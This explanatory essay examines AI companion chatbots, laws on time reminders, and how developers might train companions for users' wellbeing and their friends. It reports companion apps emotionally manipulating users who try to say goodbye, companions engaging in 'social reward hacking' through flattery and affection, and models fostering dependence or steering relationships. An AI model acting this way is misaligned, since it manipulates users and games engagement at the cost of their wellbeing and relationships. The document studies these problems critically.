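Reminders reach people who talk for hours without stopping, who probably have the most human contact to lose. Suppose a teenager in California plans to chat for four hours in one sitting and would otherwise have spent a fifth of that time with other people. When the first reminder appears after three hours, she has already lost 36 minutes of contact. If she stops immediately, she avoids losing at most another 12 minutes.

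A user may not stop when a limit or reminder tells her to. In the experiments Dolan described, most young adults exceeded the social media limits that researchers had asked them to keep. According to internal TikTok documents that NPR reported on in 2024, a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour's use reduced their average time on the app from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

Even compulsory limits can fail. In 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, David Zendle and colleagues (2023) found no sign that heavy play became less common afterward. However, their data didn't separate children from adults, so they could have missed a decline among children.

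Reminders that a chatbot isn't human have a different purpose, and probably correct few mistaken beliefs. Most of De Freitas and colleagues' participants didn't believe that an AI was a person even when told it was. People can also become attached to something without mistaking it for a human, as pet owners do.

The public-health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that these reminders could do harm. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. For someone with nobody else to talk to, a reminder that their companion isn't a person may mostly draw attention to their isolation. This effect is plausible but hasn't been measured. Companies could test for it by randomly varying the wording of reminders and asking users how they felt afterwards.

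None of the three sets of rules requires reminders to mention other people. A reminder to text a friend might encourage more human contact than one about time or machines, but it could hurt someone who has no friend to text.

### People who never signed up

All these rules are meant to protect the user. China's come closest to covering a friend's loss, because damage to a relationship affects both people, but they mention only the user's relationships and give the friend no role. Parents get alerts and controls to protect their child, not to address their own loss of the child's company.

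Under California's companion chatbot law, anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue, and the law doesn't say the person has to be a user. If a man contacted his sister less because he was talking to a chatbot, she would have to show that a violation, such as a missing reminder, caused her loss. She would have no claim under this law if the company followed every rule and her brother preferred the chatbot.

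### The case against limits for adults

Adults are entitled to spend their evenings in ways their friends regret, and the state does not monitor whether someone who takes up marathon running or reads novels until midnight calls friends less often. Xin says regulators will have to keep addressing how to balance users' autonomy with their protection.

A uniform limit would also fall hardest on people with the fewest alternatives. In the earlier example, an hour less with a companion would return more than twice as much human contact to the well-connected woman as to the isolated man, and he might lose his longest conversation of the day. A regulator can see how long each of them uses the app but not what they would have done instead.

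Rules for children already affect adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies in California must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. New York will require companies to check that a user is an adult before offering features banned for minors. An adult who wants to confide in a chatbot anonymously may therefore have to choose between an age check and a more limited companion. New York reduces this problem by requiring companies to offer at least one way to check age that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

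The argument from autonomy is weaker when a companion's design leads people to use it more than they want to. Xin cites research in which chatbots made users feel guilty for trying to leave. China requires companies to end a conversation promptly when the user asks, which protects an adult's choice instead of overriding it.

Limits that people set for themselves have the same advantage, and there is better evidence for them than for reminders. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some adults a tool for setting daily limits on their phone apps, and those adults used social media and other tempting apps for about 22 fewer minutes a day, a 16% reduction. A law could require companions to offer such a tool without deciding how much company from a machine is too much. The tool would do little for the friends of someone who is happy with the time they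 spend with a companion.

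## Training AI companions for users' wellbeing

Laws can forbid particular features, but developers choose what to reward an AI for. Most rely partly on people's reactions to short exchanges and on how often users come back. A developer would not learn from either measure that a user had, for example, stopped calling her sister.

### What developers reward

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline the usual way of training an assistant. A developer trains a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tunes it with the help of a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. This preference model gives each reply a score, and fine-tuning makes high-scoring replies more likely. In a common version, the scores are related to people's choices like this:

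chance of preferring reply A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores reply A at 2 and reply B at 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. It learns from the choices of people who see only a conversation, not the rest of the user's week. They can judge which reply sounds kinder or more helpful, but not which would leave a woman content to stay in and which would prompt her to ring her sister. Developers now also use examples generated from written rules for the AI's behaviour, but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback is still central.

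Companies also adjust the finished product, for example by testing two versions on random groups of users and keeping the one that more people return to. As De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so the companies behind them have good reason to keep people chatting. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), Knox, Bradford and colleagues cite the chatbot XiaoIce, whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

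Ratings don't reflect the effect on a friend who gets no call, but engagement figures can count the missed call as a success. If a man stays in to chat with his AI companion instead of visiting his brother, the company records a longer session than if the companion had persuaded him to go.

People also sometimes approve of conversations that may work against them. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but rates were higher when people discussed relationships. Sometimes Claude labelled a person in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. It also wrote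 romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't prove that the users were wrong to approve, because the tool identified only potential harm, and advice to leave a partner is sometimes good. But the users' partners couldn't rate the conversations.

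### Companions that make it hard to say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, which is when a company's interest in a longer session most clearly conflicts with what the user wants. They tested six popular apps, 200 times each, by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

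Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Another 13% described physically holding the user back or otherwise refusing to let them go.

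The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It was designed around mental health by a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as profit. A companion can therefore politely let people leave, but the results don't show that the other companies chose these tactics deliberately. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive boyfriend character may cling to users because its creator wrote it that way.

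De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and then leave whenever they liked. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. When it said it needed them and pleaded with them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds.

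People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, and the more forceful messages made some angry enough to reply. Many were also polite to the chatbot while repeating that they had to go.

According to the abstract, these messages boost engagement "by up to 14×", though the largest gain in time was 82 seconds. If that happened every day, it would add up to about eight hours a year. But people often end a conversation because someone is waiting for them, so those 82 seconds may be more likely than the rest of the chat to replace time with other people.

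In the experiment, guilt didn't explain why people stayed, but they had known the companion for only 15 minutes. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes accounts posted online, relevant to teenagers, in which characters acted upset when users said they would be away. Some users felt guilty about leaving, or felt that an offline relationship might be a betrayal. These accounts can't show how common such guilt is, but it could reduce users' contact with other people far more than a delayed goodbye would.

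### Alignment within a relationship

AI alignment usually means making a system do what people want or what it ought to do. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is harder when the user has a relationship with the system. Developers tend to assume that people's goals are settled before they start using an AI, and that their feedback shows whether it meets those goals. But a companion that someone confides in every night may change what that person wants, and may also lead them to judge it more generously.

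An AI companion could use flattery or affection to get longer chats and better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing, which Kirk and colleagues call "social reward hacking". This can happen without anyone intending it, because training can reinforce whatever keeps people talking. The term comes from "reward hacking", which AI researchers use for cases in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up.

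Their proposal treats human relationships as one of three dilemmas for developers, alongside the conflict between present and future wellbeing and the difficulty of protecting people's autonomy when an AI shapes their preferences. A companion can interfere with a relationship directly, for example by telling a man to leave his wife, or indirectly, by being so undemanding that people become less able to compromise or handle conflict. Since lonely people tend to become more attached to AI, weaker relationships and attachment to AI could reinforce each other.

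The paper raises questions but doesn't propose a training method, and it doesn't settle how much human contact is worth giving up for a good companion. But it identifies a serious problem with relying on what users report. A companion could reduce loneliness by making people want less company. A user might then be satisfied even though her friends heard from her half as often, and a developer would notice only by measuring her contact with others.

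### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim for

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its models shouldn't encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. The company also trains them not to engage in romantic role-play with under-18s or act as a substitute for these users' real-world relationships.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to nominate a friend, relative or carer, whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. This could bring human help in a crisis, but it would do nothing if the user gradually stopped calling that person during an ordinary month.

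Anthropic's stated standard gives more weight to what the user wants. According to ThePrint's report on a 2026 Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, Claude should behave like a thoughtful, well-informed friend who respects people's autonomy, speaks frankly and avoids fostering more dependence than they want. That allows for an adult who is happy to rely on Claude. But if Kirk and colleagues are right, how much someone wants to depend on an AI may result from using it.

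### What their tests measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes users as emotionally reliant when they show signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be 1.2 million people based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite. The estimate relies on what people write to ChatGPT, so it would miss someone who had withdrawn from friends without mentioning it.

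An updated version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 50% for the previous version, according to OpenAI's automated grader. Mental health clinicians who reviewed 507 replies found a much smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable replies than with GPT-4o, an older model, though the two results aren't directly comparable because they used different models. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed.

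Later models haven't improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports on long simulated conversations in which an AI plays a difficult user. In these tests, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with the emotional reliance policy, compared with 98.9% of its predecessor's. OpenAI considers the two comparable because the difference wasn't statistically significant. But small differences matter in a long conversation. If each reply were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 55% chance of at least one violation with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 20% with its predecessor. Real conversations would have far fewer violations, because OpenAI chose hard test cases.

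Anthropic has published less about reliance, and its account of how it protects users' wellbeing concentrates on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Reducing sycophancy could help friendships, since flattering chatbots made people less willing to apologise in experiments. In an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that people expressed more positive feelings as a chat went on.

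All these tests measure what a model writes or how people sound while using it. A reply that encourages someone to see a friend complies with OpenAI's policy whether or not the person goes. OpenAI staff helped run the 28-day trial that asked people how much they socialised, but the trial compared voices and conversation topics, not models that followed this policy more or less closely.

### Independent tests of companionship behaviour

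Outside researchers have also tested how models respond to people who treat them as companions. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) studied 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship and used their themes to generate 368 messages. In one, the user says that the AI is the only one who truly understands them. The researchers sent each message to four models and had another model, Qwen-3, classify the replies. The categories included behaviours that reinforce companionship, such as flattering users, prolonging the chat or claiming to be better than human company, and behaviours that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting that users talk to other people.

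All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. The least common kind of reinforcement was presenting the AI as better than human company. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most likely to direct users to other people when they expressed love or friendship for it. But when users revealed a vulnerability such as grief or loneliness, it set fewer boundaries than Phi-4 or OpenAI's o3-mini.

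It isn't obvious that this makes Claude worse for such users. Kaffee and colleagues contrast good boundary-setting with replies such as one telling a person with anxiety and depression that their feelings were valid. A friend might well say the same, and someone who feels understood may find it easier to seek help. The test also used single messages and a single judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) later applied the same categories with three judges, which should make the labels more reliable but no more informative about what users do afterwards.

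In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in 48,540 simulated conversations, each six turns long. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%. These averages cover topics from learning to personal finance, so they don't measure how well the models do as companions. The simulated users also have no friends, so the tests can't measure whether people neglect their friends for an AI. The researchers say that evaluations ultimately need to relate a model's behaviour to outcomes in people's lives.

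### A measure of wellbeing over three months

To train for wellbeing, a developer would first need to measure it outside the chat. Companies are well placed to do this. OpenAI says it saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance during "online experimentation", so it already tests new models with real users. It could randomly assign willing users to different versions of a model, then ask them at the start and after three months about their mood, loneliness and time spent with others.

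A company comparing how two versions of a companion app affect users' wellbeing would need to include people who stopped using the app. Otherwise, a version that drove away its unhappiest users would look good. The company should also make some new users wait for access and compare them with those who have it, in case both versions are worse than having no companion. Knox and colleagues judge harm against both a world without the companion and one with a better-designed companion.

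An invented example shows how such a trial could overturn the result of daily ratings. Version A always wants to keep chatting, and people use it for 40 minutes a day. Version B ends conversations sooner and sometimes asks whether the user has talked to a friend about the problem, and people use it for 25 minutes. Among users with people to see, a quarter of the time spent on A comes from human contact. For B the share is a fifth, but B also leads to 8 minutes of new contact:

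Version A: −(40 × 25%) + 0 = −10 minutes of human contact a day

Version B: −(25 × 20%) + 8 = +3 minutes of human contact a day

Suppose everyone starts with a wellbeing score of 60 out of 100, and gaining or losing ten minutes of daily contact changes it by 2 points after three months. Version A lowers these users' scores to 58, while version B raises them to 60.6. Another tenth of users have almost nobody to see. They benefit from A's company, but B's questions remind them of what they lack.

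| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily rating out of 10 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Wellbeing after three months, users with people to see | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| Wellbeing after three months, isolated users | 61.0 | 59.0 |
| Wellbeing after three months, all users | 58.3 | 60.4 |

A company that chose between the versions by user ratings would release version A, which would leave most users worse off. If it used average wellbeing instead, it would release version B and miss the harm to isolated users. It would have to look at the results for isolated users and other users separately to see that the two groups need different companions.

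Real effects would probably be much smaller than these, so the trial would have to be large. Comparing two versions would take about 12,500 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. If a tenth of users were isolated, detecting the same difference among them would mean recruiting about 125,000 people. Few academics could recruit that many, but a company with millions of users could.

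The trial's results would arrive too slowly to score every reply in training, but a developer could use them to learn which kinds of reply tend to precede better outcomes, and train the model to produce those. The developer would then have to repeat the trial, because the model might learn to give such replies without improving users' outcomes.

### Whether a companion should steer people

Some adults will object that they wanted companionship, not software that manages their social lives. The objection is reasonable, especially since a developer that can make people more sociable could probably influence them in other ways too. But a companion trained for engagement already steers its users. Removing human contact from a companion's training objective would not change the developer's other choices, including how the companion responds when someone says goodbye.

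Knox and colleagues distinguish between what people want now and what they want themselves to want. Someone trying to quit smoking may want a cigarette, but giving them one doesn't serve their wish to quit. A companion could ask new users whether they would like encouragement to see other people, and let them change their answer later. This would respect both users who want encouragement and those who would rather be left alone. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes a lighter approach, in which platforms warn new users that emotional support from AI may reduce their preference for human connection, and notify them when a conversation about a task turns into emotional support.

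People also disagree about what wellbeing is. Some care most about pleasure and others about meaning, and even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about the same reply. Developers can still reject a version that leaves people lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, but the choice is harder when the measures conflict. More human contact can leave someone worse off, for example if it's with an abusive partner, so surveys should ask whether people wanted the contact they had.

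### Privacy, revenue and people with nobody to call

Measuring users' contact with other people could be intrusive, since a company that already knows someone's secrets would also learn whom they see. A trial can avoid monitoring everyone by relying on volunteers who report how much time they spent with others without naming anyone. Identifying isolated users outside the trial is more difficult, because a companion would have to ask people or guess from their conversations. Asking is more respectful, although some people would be embarrassed to answer.

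Lost revenue may be the biggest obstacle. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single exchange with an invented app. People's intention to stop using the app averaged 74 out of 100 when the companion tried to restrain the user physically, compared with 46 after a neutral farewell. So companies have some commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics. But they have little such reason to drop the promise of one more thing, which kept users longest in the earlier experiment and didn't make people any more likely to want to quit.

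How much a company would lose depends on how it makes money. An app funded by advertising loses money whenever someone leaves early. A subscription brings in the same amount whether the customer chats for ten minutes a day or two hours, and shorter chats cost less to run. A subscription company could therefore afford to encourage users to see their friends, as long as those users still thought the app was worth paying for.

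Encouraging users to see people could hurt those who have nobody to see, as could some of the reminders that laws require. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT replies that they "deserve connection with others too". For a housebound widow, an AI companion that is good company may be the best option. It could still mention a telephone befriending service or a local lunch club, if one exists and she is interested. The trial in which first-year students texted each other suggests that giving people someone willing to talk can work better than advising them to find someone.

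### When other people bear the cost

A companion could pass every test of its user's wellbeing and still do harm overall. Suppose a version raises a user's wellbeing by 1 point and lowers that of two close friends by 0.6 points each, because they see less of her:

1 − (2 × 0.6) = −0.2

A company that measured only the effects on its users would consider this a success. Under the framework that Kirk and colleagues propose, it wouldn't necessarily be a failure either. That framework is mainly about conflicts within one person, so friends matter because the user needs them. Knox and colleagues do count harm to other people, but they don't try to weigh it against benefits to the user.

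There is a good case for considering only the user's interests, since the user chose the companion. If she asked it whether to spend Saturday alone, and it secretly weighed her brother's wish for a visit against her need for rest, its advice would partly serve him, and she would be right to stop trusting it.

That is a strong argument about how a companion should behave in a conversation, but a weaker one about how a company should choose between designs. If two versions are about equally good for users, the company can release the one that is better for the users' friends without betraying anyone, and it can be open about doing so. If one version is much better for users, as it might be for very isolated people, their gain may well outweigh what others lose.

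The loss of human attention deserves more weight for some people than for others, especially small children and older people with few visitors. An AI companion used by parents or carers should therefore meet a higher standard than one whose users mostly give up time with other busy adults. It could meet much of that standard openly, for example by offering to pause while a parent is looking after a child.

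Users' wellbeing can also depend on whether their friends use companions. A woman may benefit from her own companion but lose more because her friends have started using theirs. A trial that randomly assigns individuals would miss most of this effect, as it would with social media. A company could measure more of it by assigning the same version to everyone at a university, then comparing universities given different versions. It could also ask users to invite a friend or relative to answer a few questions, such as whether they still hear from the user as often as they would like. OpenAI already asks users to nominate a trusted contact in a similar way.
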